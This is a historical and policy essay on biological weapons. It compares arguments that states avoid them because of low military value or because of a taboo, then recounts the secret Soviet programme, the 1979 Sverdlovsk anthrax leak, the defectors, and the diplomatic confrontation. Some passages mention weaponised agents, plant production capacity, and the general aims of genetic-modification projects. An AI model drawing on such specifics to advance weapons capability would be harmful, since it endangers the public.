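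Two dozen countries tried to build biological weapons even though the weapons seem so unattractive. Cross and Carus argue that many programmes began without a clear military purpose. Influential scientists such as Frederick Banting in Canada, Paul Fildes in Britain and Wouter Basson in South Africa pressed for them. These scientists saw that microbes might in theory become weapons, but had only vague ideas about how an army would use them. Some programmes already had staff and money when the search for a military rationale began. Fear of an enemy's programme also played a part, especially in the Second World War, though the intelligence behind it was often poor. Leaders did not always have full control. Hitler explicitly forbade offensive biological work, and the SS pursued it anyway.

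Cross and Carus do see one lasting use for these weapons, in covert operations. Secret services value a poison that is hard to trace, and most programmes since the Second World War have belonged to intelligence and security agencies and concentrated on assassination. Navalny's death fits this pattern closely if the European governments are right about it. The same agencies might also use biological agents to damage crops, livestock or infrastructure without open war.

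Cross and Carus infer that biological weapons have little military value from the fact that states have so rarely used them. This is the weak point in the argument, because the rarity of use is what needs explaining, and someone who believed in a taboo could cite the same fact. Avoiding this circularity requires evidence of low value that does not depend on non-use, such as Kissinger's reasoning in 1969 and the poor results of the small attacks that did take place. Japan's campaign is harder to interpret, because a single case in the 1940s is little evidence of what a modern state could do.

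### The taboo

Bentley (2023), in *The Biological Weapons Taboo*, argues that explanations based on usefulness leave out disgust. A taboo is stronger than an ordinary norm because it leads people to reject an option before weighing its benefits and drawbacks. Most people, for example, would refuse to eat human flesh without considering its nutritional value.

Several features of disease could produce this reaction. Germs are invisible and invade the body, so an infected person can't run from them as they might from a gunman. Contagion adds the fear that victims will infect others. Bentley also mentions the belief that biological weapons strike indiscriminately, though she concedes that this is not always true. An attacker can aim anthrax fairly narrowly, and ordinary weapons such as landmines can be indiscriminate too.

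Bentley cites the negotiators as evidence that the taboo influenced the treaty. James Leonard, an American ambassador involved in the talks, spoke of getting the taboo "on the books". On this view, the Convention wrote an existing revulsion into law. Bentley also finds appeals to norms in later American and British security strategies, and believes COVID-19 has made the taboo stronger than ever by giving people a vivid idea of what a biological attack might be like.

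Bentley argues that the exposure of the Soviet programme in the early 1990s strengthened the taboo against biological weapons by leading to greater condemnation of them. Other states did not conclude that the ban was worthless and start their own programmes. The United States, which had given up its weapons more than twenty years earlier, did not take them up again.

No wave of rearmament followed the Soviet cheating. A norm can survive a violation if other states treat it as a scandal and not as permission. But the American response is also what one would expect from Kissinger's argument, since the United States had decided in 1969 that it did not need biological weapons to deter the Soviet Union, and Soviet cheating did not change that. Bentley's example is good evidence that one large violation need not destroy a ban, but much weaker evidence that revulsion held this one together.

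The policy documents have a similar weakness. A government that writes about the importance of norms may be sincere, but its statement does not show whether disgust ever stopped an official who wanted a biological weapon. Bentley does not claim that the taboo is perfect, and accepts that some people have considered biological warfare a realistic option.

### Can a taboo be dangerous?

McCauley and Payne accept that there is a taboo, but worry about relying on it. They start from Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, two American strategists who argued in 1961 that arms control should make war less likely. Because nobody can be sure of another country's intentions, Schelling and Halperin wanted states to limit the capabilities that frighten their rivals most. A taboo on use means that a government's neighbour ought not to release anthrax, but it does not limit the neighbour's ability to produce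 it.

The Convention bans possession, but McCauley and Payne argue that this prohibition has become weak in practice, while the prohibition on use has grown stronger. Most states have withdrawn their reservations to the Geneva Protocol, but they have no agreed way to check one another's laboratories. Many countries can therefore keep facilities that look threatening, and people's horror of the weapons makes the threat feel worse.

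A frightened government may then attack first. Nuclear powers can deter one another, but a biological attack may be hard to trace, so the threat of retaliation is a weaker deterrent. McCauley and Payne believe this makes preventive war more tempting, especially against governments that others already regard as rogues. They wrote after the United States and its allies had invaded Iraq over suspected weapons of mass destruction, and they cite several American leaders, including President Obama, who refused to rule out preventive force.

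Iraq is a good example of how much harm false suspicion can do, but it is less clear that the taboo was to blame. American leaders in 2003 also feared nuclear and chemical weapons, and they were already hostile to Saddam Hussein. If people had felt no particular horror at biological weapons, there might have been fewer preventive wars over them, but there might also have been more of the weapons. McCauley and Payne want to keep the taboo and combine it with inspections and limits on capabilities, as states have done for chemical weapons.

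In 2010, McCauley and Payne also expected biological weapons to spread further unless states adopted such measures. States did not adopt them, and Cross and Carus see no increase in the number of programmes since. As far as outsiders can tell, the unverified ban has been more stable than McCauley and Payne feared.

### Where the two explanations come apart

States would rarely use biological weapons whether the reason was low military value or revulsion, so the absence of biological war doesn't show which explanation is right. A few other facts are better evidence.

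The American renunciation of germ weapons does not fit a strict taboo, under which officials would have rejected the weapons without considering their advantages. The United States developed them for a quarter of a century, and officials then held a formal review and discussed in some detail what the weapons were good for. The norm against poison and disease in war was already old when the programme began, but it did not prevent the programme. Officials seem to have weighed the weapons' usefulness before giving them up, though revulsion may have made the decision easier to defend in public.

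The secrecy of biological weapons programmes is better evidence for the norm. Governments that have nuclear weapons usually want their enemies to know, but only the United States and Egypt have ever admitted to a biological capability while they had one. Although Cross and Carus doubt that norms are the main restraint, they take this secrecy as a sign that norms matter, because in their view governments fear the political consequences of exposure.

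States have other reasons to keep a weapon secret, and they hid these programmes long before the Convention. A poison meant for assassinations is useless once the target's doctors know what to look for. An army may want to stop its enemy from preparing a vaccine. These reasons do not explain why governments still hide programmes that ended decades ago. China has never acknowledged its old programme, and the State Department says that Russia has made it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet one. Officials may still be protecting technical knowledge or trying not to admit a treaty violation. But embarrassment is surely part of the reason, and officials would not be embarrassed without a norm against biological weapons.

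Secrecy about a biological weapons program shows that violating the norm has consequences, but not that they are severe enough to deter anyone. It also does not show that officials feel disgust, because a minister who thinks germ warfare is acceptable will still hide it if exposure would bring sanctions.

Cross and Carus regard the trend in the number of programmes as evidence for their own side. The norms have arguably been challenged more in recent years, yet they see no increase in the number of states with programmes. If the norm were the main thing holding states back, weakening it should have led to more weapons. This is a reasonable test, but nobody has a good way to measure the strength of a norm. Bentley looks at roughly the same period and concludes that the taboo has become stronger. If she is right, her theory also predicts few programmes. A norm could also weaken somewhat and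 still be strong enough to hold states back.

The pattern of assassinations offers some support for the argument from usefulness. Some states have been willing to use biological weapons where they have a practical advantage, as untraceable poisons. According to Cross and Carus, biological assassinations have always involved toxins, and they know of only one case in which anyone considered an infectious agent. Toxins can't spread back to the attacker's own side, so the preference for them is consistent with governments choosing on practical grounds. Believers in the taboo could reply that toxins arouse less horror than disease does, and that the killers always deny responsibility.

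The two explanations are also hard to separate because the norm affects how useful the weapons are. Cross and Carus argue that biological weapons make a poor deterrent because a state cannot announce that it has them. It cannot do so because nearly every country has joined the Convention and would condemn the announcement, so the norm has removed one of the weapons' main potential uses. The norm probably also makes them harder to develop. An army that must hide its germs cannot train large numbers of troops with them, test them openly or discuss in its journals how to use them. Some of the low military value that Cross and Carus describe may therefore be a result of the ban.

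The influence runs in the other direction too. States found it easy to condemn biological weapons because the leading Western powers had already decided that they could do without them. Many people also find nuclear weapons horrifying, and no state has used one in war since 1945, but the states that have them consider them essential and have not agreed to a ban.

States seem to have given up biological weapons more because the weapons had little value than because of the norm against them, though the norm seems to help explain why hardly any states have openly gone back to them. Neither explanation accounts well for the Soviet Union, whose leaders expanded their programme despite the treaty and the doubts that had persuaded Nixon.

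### The missing comparison

Brown and Friedman noted that nobody has a reliable estimate of how much the Convention itself achieved. It is hard to see how anyone could produce one, since that would require comparing the actual world with one in which nobody signed the Convention.

Comparing members with non-members does little to show whether the treaty itself restrains states. Only a handful of states remain outside, and they are not a random sample. Some are very poor and would be unlikely to build biological weapons anyway. Israel and Egypt have fought several wars with their neighbours and have security reasons both for staying out and for wanting unconventional weapons. If one of them turned out to have a programme, it would be impossible to tell whether staying outside the treaty had caused it.

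It is also hard to isolate the Convention's effect by comparing the years before and after 1975. The number of programmes peaked after the treaty took effect and then fell, but the Cold War ended during the decline, the governments of Rhodesia and South Africa were replaced, and Iraq lost a war. Britain, France and the United States had ended their programmes before the treaty. Excluding all these cases leaves few programmes whose end could plausibly be credited to the Convention. Its main effect may have been to keep other states from ever starting programmes, which a count of known programmes would not show.

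The most helpful evidence would be a written record of why a government that seriously considered biological weapons after 1975 decided against them. The treaty would deserve some of the credit if officials worried about being caught or condemned, but less if they thought the weapons would not work or other arms were better. Cross and Carus note that governments keep these deliberations as secret as the weapons, so outsiders have no insight into most such decisions.

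## How the Soviet Union broke the treaty in secret

The Soviet Union made the opposite choice to Nixon's at almost the same time. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, writes that the Central Committee of the Communist Party approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the very end of 1971. Soviet diplomats had opposed a separate treaty on biological weapons until that year, but then negotiated its final wording with the Americans. The Soviet Union signed the treaty in April 1972 and continued the expansion. The whole offensive programme became illegal when the treaty took effect in 1975.

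The Soviet records of the decision are still secret. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, explains that the officers and officials who ran the programme have discussed it only to deny that it existed or to call it defensive. Most of what outsiders know comes from scientists and managers in the programme's civilian branch, some of whom defected. They could describe their own laboratories, but they were not cleared to know why the country's leaders made the decision.

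Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, published a few internal memoranda from 1989 and 1990 in which senior officials argue over how much to admit to the West. The memoranda prove that the deception reached the top of the government, but they were written almost twenty years after the decision to break the treaty and do not explain it. Historians can therefore be sure that the programme existed, but have had to reconstruct the motives behind it.

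### A programme in decline

The programme was already more than forty years old, having begun with a secret decree in 1928. It grew after 1945, when Soviet troops in Manchuria captured staff and documents from Unit 731, the centre of Japan's germ warfare. According to Alibek and Handelman (1999), in *Biohazard*, engineers followed the Japanese blueprints to build an army research complex at Sverdlovsk. Over the next two decades, Soviet scientists made weapons out of anthrax, plague, tularaemia, smallpox, botulinum toxin and several other agents. *Biohazard* is the memoir of Ken Alibek, an army doctor who became second-in-command of the programme's civilian branch and moved to the United States in 1992.

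By the late 1960s the Soviet biological weapons programme was making little progress. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later worked in it, claimed that the high command considered closing it because it was so unproductive. Zilinskas gives two probable reasons for the decline. The first is that most senior officers had come to believe that nuclear weapons were far superior to biological and chemical ones, a view close to that of American officials. The second is that Soviet biology was backward. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko had persuaded Stalin, and then Khrushchev, to suppress genetics, and he remained influential until 1964. As a result, most Soviet microbiologists in the early 1970s did not understand molecular biology, let alone know how to make weapons with it.

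### The decision of 1971

Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist, changed the generals' minds. He became a full member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1970, at about 36, and was soon one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the country's highest decision-making body. He probably knew from contacts abroad that Western biologists were learning to cut genes out of one organism and insert them into another. He also knew that Soviet laboratories could not do this.

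In 1970 or early 1971 Ovchinnikov reportedly sent the Central Committee a memorandum saying that the country needed the new techniques to develop biological weapons, and that this would take a long and expensive effort like the one that produced the atomic bomb. The account comes from Vladimir Pasechnik, an institute director who later defected. Pasechnik never read the memorandum but learned its contents from friends at the Academy. Ovchinnikov supposedly said that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas, who wrote a 2012 history of the programme with Leitenberg, does not know whether he said it. Several former weapons scientists they interviewed for the history believed that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in such weapons and wanted money and influence.

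Ovchinnikov's main ally in the army was General Yefim Smirnov, a physician who had directed the biological weapons programme since the 1950s and had high hopes for it. Smirnov was under pressure from officers who considered the programme useless. Ovchinnikov gave him the new argument that the Americans would probably use genetic engineering to create deadlier germs. Zilinskas thinks the General Staff, the army's central planning body, made the final decision, because Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, took little interest in military technology and left such choices to the generals.

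Brezhnev may have had political reasons to agree. He was improving relations with the United States, which some of his colleagues disliked. He is said to have told the Politburo in 1971 that communists had to "string along with the capitalists for a while" while continuing massive military programmes. A secret weapons programme that borrowed Western science would have fitted this policy.

Accounts differ on the date of the decision. Zilinskas puts it between 1969 and 1971 and mentions a top-secret edict of 1971. Smithson, in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, describes a 1971 decree that started the modern programme and a 1973 decree that set up its civilian organisation. Alibek and Handelman attribute everything to a decree by Brezhnev in 1973. The accounts probably describe successive steps, with approval in 1971 and most of the organising in 1973. In 1974 the government issued another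 edict, which promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry.

### Biopreparat

The new civilian organisation was called Biopreparat. To outsiders it was a state pharmaceutical enterprise, and many of its plants did make medicines and veterinary products, some for export. It secretly worked for the 15th Directorate of the General Staff, the military office in charge of biological weapons, which funded it and supplied most of its staff. Alibek, who was a colonel, never wore his uniform there. He carried two sets of identity papers, one as a civilian employee and one showing his military rank.

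Most recruits did not know what they were joining. In 1975 an interviewer told Alibek, then a medical student in Siberia, only that the job had something to do with biological defence. According to Smithson, newcomers typically studied how a particular virus or bacterium causes disease, and were ordered not to talk to colleagues in neighbouring laboratories. Those who rose a level were told that their work would protect the country against an aggressive American programme. Only those who rose further were told that the purpose was offensive, and few of them learned everything that went on in their own institute.

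Many of the scientists objected to the work but were afraid to leave. They lived in closed cities that did not appear on maps, the KGB (the secret police) spied on them constantly, and no newspaper or court would have taken up a complaint. These conditions help explain how the state kept its violation of the treaty secret even though tens of thousands of people took part. Only a few of them knew enough to expose it, and the first senior defector did not reach the West until 1989.

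Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 Soviet research, development and production facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Smithson puts the workforce at about 65,000, including roughly 30,000 at Biopreparat, 15,000 under the 15th Directorate and 10,000 at the Ministry of Agriculture, which worked on diseases of crops and livestock. Alibek's memoir gives a similar total of more than 60,000 at the programme's peak in the late 1980s, and *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek* (Alibek, 1999) gives about 32,000 for Biopreparat. Smithson relies partly on the memoir, however, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

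The buildings are better evidence of the programme's size, because Western experts have been inside some of them. The plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan had ten fermenters, each four storeys high with a capacity of 20,000 litres. Smithson writes that the plant could have made 300 metric tons of anthrax in ten months. Stepnogorsk was one of at least seven or eight plants the state kept for wartime production. Leitenberg estimates that together they could have started producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order to prepare for a major war.

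Estimates of how much the plants produced are less certain. Alibek and Handelman write of hundreds of tons of stored anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox. The CIA and the US Defense Department thought Alibek exaggerated how much the Soviet Union made each year. But a state with large standby plants doesn't need a large stockpile if it expects some warning of war.

By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested and proved 13 agents and their delivery systems. In the laboratory, its scientists had bred anthrax that resisted several antibiotics. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that they had also altered plague bacteria so that standard tests would miss an infection until a late stage. In a project called Hunter, scientists tried to combine bacteria with viruses, so that the antibiotic given to kill the bacteria would release the virus. Such research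 had justified expanding the program almost twenty years earlier, but Leitenberg notes that the stockpiles in 1990 still consisted entirely of older strains that had not been genetically modified.

### Six factors behind the expansion

Zilinskas identifies six factors that led to the decision. He infers them from interviews, memoirs and studies of how the Soviet military chose its other weapons. No Soviet leader is known to have given any of them as a reason.

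The Soviet Union already had a biological weapons programme. Even if some commanders thought it ineffective, it had institutes, trained staff, a test site and a general who wanted to keep it going. Ovchinnikov could therefore propose modernising it, which is easier than persuading a government to start from nothing. The United States also had a programme, but Nixon closed it, so having one did not make expansion inevitable.

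The Soviet Union could hide its weapons programme within a large civilian industry that grew microbes to make drugs, dietary supplements and protein. A new organisation with laboratories and fermenters could pass as part of this industry, because a visitor would have seen much the same equipment in a weapons plant as in a civilian one.

As in Canada, Britain and South Africa, scientists pressed for the programme. They wanted money for genetics and learned that they could get it by talking about weapons. Nearly all the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed named Ovchinnikov as the decisive influence. The interviewees may have overrated him, since they knew much more about the Academy than about the General Staff.

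The Soviet military was eager to copy any new Western technology. Former planners told American researchers in the early 1990s that most new Soviet weapons had been a response to American ones. These interviews are weak evidence about the biological programme, because the two volumes that resulted from them contain nothing about biology. But there are signs of copying in that programme too. Leitenberg finds that virtually every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed one already visible in the American programme before 1969. One Soviet bomblet closely resembled an American design that the Pentagon had declassified, according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book. Zilinskas supposes that probably nobody on the General Staff opposed getting new weapons from biotechnology, but this is hard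 to reconcile with his own account of the officers who wanted to shut the programme down.

The General Staff also had to prepare for possible wars with the United States and China. It believed that the United States was ahead in missiles and other strategic weapons, and Soviet troops had fought Chinese troops on the border in 1969. Biological weapons might have helped to offset American technology and the size of China's population.

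Finally, Soviet leaders had good reason to expect that they could keep the programme secret. A secret weapon could not deter an enemy, but an enemy that did not know which germs to expect could not prepare vaccines or treatments. Secrecy also let the Soviet Union appear to comply with the treaty. The Convention may even have made cheating more attractive, because a government that believes its rivals have given up germ weapons has less reason to spend money on defending against them, which would leave it more exposed to a rival that had kept them.

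### Contagion and distance

Leitenberg and Zilinskas asked the former weapons scientists how the army meant to use the weapons. None of the scientists had been cleared to see war plans, so their answers were educated guesses based on conversations with military colleagues. Zilinskas combined these guesses with what historians know about Soviet strategy to work out which agents would have suited which kind of war.

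The Soviet General Staff expected an all-out nuclear war to leave the Soviet Union in worse condition than the United States. Contagious disease offered a way to make the damage more equal. If Soviet forces released smallpox or plague over a few North American cities, the disease might spread by itself among people who had survived the bombs. Smallpox kills about 30 percent of its victims, and untreated pneumonic plague about 80 percent. A vaccine existed for smallpox and antibiotics for plague, but scientists could promise the generals new strains that were deadlier or resisted treatment. Contagion also meant that fewer weapons would have to reach their targets, and an ocean would separate the epidemic from Soviet territory.

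Many of the scientists thought that the target was China, whose army and population were too large for the Soviet Union to match. A contagious agent would have been a liability there, because an epidemic could easily have spread to neighbouring countries. Nearly everyone in the Soviet Union had been vaccinated against smallpox, but vaccination was far less common in Afghanistan, Burma, Nepal and Pakistan. Zilinskas therefore thinks a non-contagious agent would have made more sense, and suggests Marburg virus, which kills more than 80 percent of those it infects and had no vaccine or effective treatment. The Soviet programme did turn Marburg into a weapon. The virus can in fact pass between people through blood and other body fluids, but much less easily than smallpox.

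Alibek's recollections partly fit this reasoning. By his account, as Smithson reports it, a list he helped update in 1989 classed smallpox and plague as strategic weapons, for use against distant cities. Tularaemia, glanders and Venezuelan equine encephalitis, which rarely or never spread between people, were for use against enemy reserves and supply units about 100 to 150 kilometres behind the front, where Soviet troops might soon arrive. Anthrax and Marburg could serve both purposes. The list suggests that planners considered where a disease might spread. But they cannot have required a contagious disease for attacking America, since Alibek also describes plans to use anthrax against American cities.

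The American half of the reconstruction is doubtful because the Soviet Union seems to have had no way to deliver the germs. Its proven systems were spray tanks and cluster bombs for medium-range bombers, which Leitenberg says could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska. Alibek recalls a 1988 meeting at which officers told him of a decision to arm SS-18 intercontinental missiles with biological agents and asked how long it would take to fill them. He may well be right about the plan, but Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union ever had a biological warhead for such a missile. The Federation of American Scientists quotes a statement in the 2012 history that nobody ever completed or tested such a system for the SS-18.

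If the bombers were the only means of delivery, the targets would have been Europe and China, where contagious disease posed the greatest danger to the Soviet side, so smallpox and plague would have had no obvious military use. One theory in the 2012 history, Bangor Daily News reports, is that the Soviet Union developed biological weapons for sabotage or terrorism. A contagious agent would suit that purpose because a saboteur would need only a little of it. Or the army may never have settled on a purpose, and scientists and officials may have kept developing agents because that was their job. Leitenberg and Zilinskas admit they could not establish whom the Soviet Union meant to attack or when.

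A contagious weapon can infect its owner's own people, and this happened in the Soviet Union. In the early 1970s smallpox escaped from an open-air test in the Aral Sea and infected a scientist on a passing research ship, who took it home to the port of Aralsk. Zilinskas writes that eleven more people caught it and five of them died. He dates the outbreak to 1972, while Smithson dates it to July 1971. Either way, it happened at about the time the programme was expanding, and the Soviet Union kept smallpox in its arsenal.

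This counts against the idea that fear of blowback keeps states away from weapons that spread by themselves. If Zilinskas is right, Soviet planners saw contagion as a reason to be careful about where they used a weapon, and as an advantage in a war with a distant enemy. Smallpox and plague were certainly in the programme, but the evidence for the planners' reasoning is much weaker. The argument about oceans and borders is Zilinskas's own, and no Soviet document has confirmed it.

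### The belief that America was cheating

All the scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had to attend KGB briefings, where officers told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some found the briefings crude, but others, especially in the army, may have believed them because they had no other source of information.

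It is harder to know what Soviet leaders believed. Foreign and American journalists watched the United States destroy its weapons, and Zilinskas is sure that the heads of Soviet intelligence knew the American programme had ended, but they may not have told everyone else. Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped the generals get money for new weapons. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a visit to former American weapons laboratories that were becoming a cancer research centre, and complained that the visit had been superficial. Soviet officials could also suspect that the Americans had moved the work to universities and private companies, which was almost impossible to disprove because neither side allowed inspections.

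The United States had also encouraged the suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American research on chemical and biological weapons to mislead Soviet scientists. After Nixon's announcement in November 1969, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive biological programme. Leitenberg writes that other government agencies did not know about this. The National Security Council and the CIA found out in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year, before anyone had signed the Convention.

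Garthoff (2000) notes in *Polyakov's Run* that Soviet work on biological weapons intensified soon afterwards. Dmitri Polyakov was a Soviet intelligence officer who secretly worked for the Americans and passed on some of the false reports. The timing makes it plausible that the reports had an effect, but Ovchinnikov was lobbying for genetics in the same period, and Soviet leaders had been worried about American germ weapons for years. Garthoff also traced a top-secret decree of August 1967 that called for Soviet preparations to match the American programme, which was real at that time.

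Leitenberg concludes that the operation was foolish but did not lead the Soviet Union to violate the treaty. He interviewed former Politburo staff, foreign ministry officials and senior scientists from the programme. He adds that he found no mention of the false reports in the Central Committee papers he has seen, and that Soviet intelligence never located the supposed American programme. His conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. The papers date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision, and the scientists at least were not in a position to know what had persuaded the Politburo in 1971.

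Leitenberg's book with Zilinskas allows for more of an effect. It calls the operation "a horrendous mistake" and suggests that it may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped. According to the Bangor Daily News, the book also argues that Soviet officials increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought the United States was doing the same. The two positions are compatible. Soviet leaders could have decided to break the treaty for their own reasons, and then made more anthrax because they believed the false reports.

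## How the violation came to light and what followed

Western intelligence missed most of the Soviet programme, and the first strong evidence of it came from an accident.

### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. The explanation was believable because anthrax had occurred in the region's livestock since before the 1917 revolution, and sheep and cattle south of the city did fall ill that spring. Local authorities put up posters about uninspected meat and burned what they found at road checkpoints. The KGB confiscated the hospital records.

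Soviet doctors repeated the explanation on a visit to the United States in 1988. They described 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal, with 64 deaths. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) reports that Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and longtime supporter of a ban on biological weapons, called this account "completely plausible". The CIA had earlier asked him to review its evidence, and he had found it mostly second-hand. An American professor living in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak had noticed nothing unusual.

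Meselson was finally able to take a team to the city in June 1992. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reconstructs the outbreak from gravestones, pathologists' notes, interviews and a government list of 68 dead whose families were due compensation. The researchers removed three people from the list because their tissue samples did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added one unidentified man, bringing the total to 66 deaths. They also traced 11 survivors.

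The team knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of the 77 patients, and it mapped where each of them had probably spent the daytime in the first week of April, before falling ill. Of these, 57 had probably been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility, to the southern edge of the city. Three others worked elsewhere but lived in the strip.

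Five army reservists helped establish the date. They lived and worked outside the area but had attended daytime classes at a base next to Compound 19, beginning on Monday 2 April. The first patient fell ill on 4 April. Local airport records showed that between those dates the wind blew along the strip only on the Monday, and it seldom did again that month. Livestock had died in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Contaminated meat is very unlikely to have produced a pattern that followed the wind, and autopsies showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria.

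The map showed where the anthrax came from, but not why the army had it. The general purpose criterion allows vaccine research, which might have explained a small amount, so the size of the leak seemed important. About 2 percent of the workers in a ceramics pipe shop 2.8 kilometres downwind had died. Using an American estimate of the lethal dose and data from monkey experiments, Meselson and colleagues calculated that this death rate could have occurred if each worker inhaled about nine spores. That implied a leak of only a few milligrams. Other monkey data implied a leak 150 times larger, nearly a gram.

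American weapons experts thought the leak must have involved pounds of anthrax. William Patrick, a veteran of the American programme, said that he and others "hooted" at Meselson's lower figures. But the size of the leak doesn't show how much anthrax the factory was making, since even a very large plant can have a small leak. Alibek said that Compound 19 was producing anthrax on an industrial scale.

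Alibek told the American documentary series PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system, and that hundreds of thousands might have died if the wind had blown towards the city. That figure looks much too high. Between 1 and 2 percent of the staff at the ceramics factory fell ill, and the same rate across the whole city would have meant at most 24,000 cases.

The Russian military went on denying the accident. In 1998 General Valentin Yevstigneyev, a senior official responsible for biological defence, claimed that nobody at the base had fallen ill, but the government's compensation list included five residents of Compound 19.

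### What American intelligence missed

American agencies first heard of the outbreak in October 1979, months after it happened, through Soviet émigrés and a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt. Analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted communications from the spring and found signs they had not understood at the time, including roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19 and a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister.

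Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* claims that Western analysts "had completely missed any clue" that the Soviet Union was making material for biological weapons. This is a little unfair, since the analysts had long suspected the Sverdlovsk facility. But they had no idea how much was going on elsewhere.

By March 1980 an American intelligence committee had concluded that there was a "high probability" of an active weapons programme at the facility. The U.S. State Department's declassified *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* records the department's dissent. The department agreed that the accident involved weapons stocks but saw too little evidence that the site was still producing them.

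The committee was right about the source, but some of the reasoning behind the American case was wrong. A CIA memorandum from about the same time treated the army's control of the emergency response as evidence of a weapons accident. Meselson and colleagues later found that soldiers had taken little or no part in the medical work. Because people went on dying for weeks, analysts also assumed that the later victims had eaten infected meat. But inhaled spores can survive in the lungs for a long time, and one victim fell ill about six weeks after the leak.

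The Reagan administration made Sverdlovsk a major part of its case that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty. It also accused Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge that investigators eventually found unsubstantiated. Outside scientists therefore had some reason to distrust the better-founded accusation about Sverdlovsk, and without access to the city they could not settle the matter independently.

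The programme continued after the accident. According to Yeltsin, the regional party chief in 1979, the KGB chairman got the defence minister to order the Sverdlovsk production facilities scrapped, but the army moved the work to another region. Wampler and Blanton write that the new plant at Stepnogorsk was meant to replace the lost production.

### The defectors

Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in October 1989. He had directed one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes, according to CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland. He told British officials how large Biopreparat was and described its efforts to engineer new pathogens. Alibek, who knew about more of Biopreparat's work, defected in the autumn of 1992.

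Britain and the United States already had a good deal of intelligence pointing to an offensive programme, but they lacked a witness who could explain what went on inside the buildings. Satellite images can show a factory, but not whether its fermenters hold a vaccine strain or a weapon. The West learned the programme's full size only through the two men's defections, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Satellite images then helped officials check the defectors' accounts and choose which sites to visit.

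Exposure therefore depended on a forgotten filter and a few people willing and able to leave, neither of which is a dependable safeguard. Pasechnik defected more than fourteen years after the treaty took effect, when Soviet controls were weakening.

### The confrontation with Gorbachev

Soviet officials quickly understood how much Pasechnik could reveal. In January 1990 the foreign ministry suggested exchanging some information with the United States and telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation. Documents published by Hoffman show that the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected because this would contradict Moscow's statements that it had never had biological weapons. The foreign ministry withdrew the proposal the next day, blaming "unfortunate ambiguous wording".

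The American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow on 14 May 1990. Leitenberg dates the protest to mid-March, but the May date is more reliable because Hoffman's documents include a Soviet official's detailed notes of it. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, sent the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, a misleading account of the programme, about which officials were also deceiving foreign governments.

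The West kept the matter private. James Baker, the American secretary of state, handed a paper on it to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, in a limousine. Shevardnadze said he didn't think it could be true but would check. In August he told Baker, "We have no biological weapons," using talking points that officials had drafted in Zaikov's office.

By Leitenberg's count, American and British leaders or officials pressed Gorbachev and Shevardnadze as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991 to close the programme, without success. Leitenberg is certain from the Politburo papers that Gorbachev knew the programme existed when he denied it. Since 1986 Soviet leaders had discussed destroying the stockpiles while keeping everything else, which would have let them make new weapons later.

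Gorbachev was also in a weak position. He was dealing with food shortages, German reunification and demands for independence, and had come to depend on hardliners. Western leaders wanted his cooperation on other matters and were reluctant to humiliate him in public.

American and British officials visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. Long negotiations over access had given the staff time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At one institute, the hosts claimed that a quarantine prevented them from showing the plague laboratories. At another, technicians admitted working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. The visitors left more suspicious than before, but without conclusive proof of weapons production.

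### Yeltsin's admission and the trilateral talks

Russian President Boris Yeltsin privately admitted the violation to President George H. W. Bush in February 1992. In April he banned the programme by decree, and in May he told an interviewer that the KGB had acknowledged military work caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. He also said that experts had still been hiding the truth from him. Leitenberg thinks Yeltsin imagined he could end the programme by decree, and points out that Yeltsin left the officers who ran it in their posts.

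New defectors reported that the work was continuing. Officials from Russia, Britain and the United States met in Moscow and issued the Trilateral Statement in September 1992. Russia said in the statement, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, that it had ended offensive research, halved the staff of its military biological programmes and cut their research funding by 30 percent. It agreed to open non-military sites to visits at any time, provided commercial secrets were protected. Working groups were to arrange visits to military sites "on a reciprocal basis", according to a State Department announcement also published by the Federation.

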